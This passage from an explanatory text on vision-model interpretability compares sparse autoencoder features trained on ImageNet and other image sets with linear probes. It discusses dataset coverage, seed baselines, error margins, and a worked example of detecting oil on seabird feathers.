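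Exemplars and co-activation maps drawn from ImageNet also depend on its photographs. Choosing features with an ImageNet classifier, as Colin and colleagues did, adds another limit, because it probably leaves out most features for things like lighting or lens distortion.

Grandien and colleagues trained their dictionary on web photographs, and Stevens and colleagues trained one on fish images. These dictionaries show that the method works beyond ImageNet, but they don't show what an ImageNet dictionary misses. To find that out, researchers would train one SAE on ImageNet and another on a random sample of web photographs, using the same encoder and settings, and look for features in the second that have no match in the first. As a baseline, they would also need to compare two SAEs trained on the same images with different seeds, because many features fail to match even then.

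### What a probe does well

A probe is usually the better tool for a question that researchers can state in advance. It gives a number that others can check, with a margin of error, while a list of interesting features has no comparable figure. With 50,000 validation images and an accuracy of 88 per cent, chance in the choice of images accounts for only about ±0.3 percentage points. This margin doesn't cover wrong labels or the effect of reporting the best of many probes, but researchers can study those separately.

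A probe's failure can also be informative. Labeling an image positive when a ReLU feature's activation passes a threshold is a form of linear classification. So if no linear classifier can separate oiled seabirds from clean ones in the embeddings, no single ReLU feature can either, and there is no point in searching thousands of feature pages for one.

Probes don't have to use ImageNet's classes either. Suppose someone browsing seabird photographs finds a feature that seems to respond to oil on feathers. She could set a threshold for its activation, then label 200 new photographs, half of them showing oil, without looking at the activations. If the feature classifies 180 correctly, its accuracy is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 85 to 93. A probe trained on other labelled photographs and tested on the same 200 would show whether the embeddings contain information about oil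 that the feature misses.
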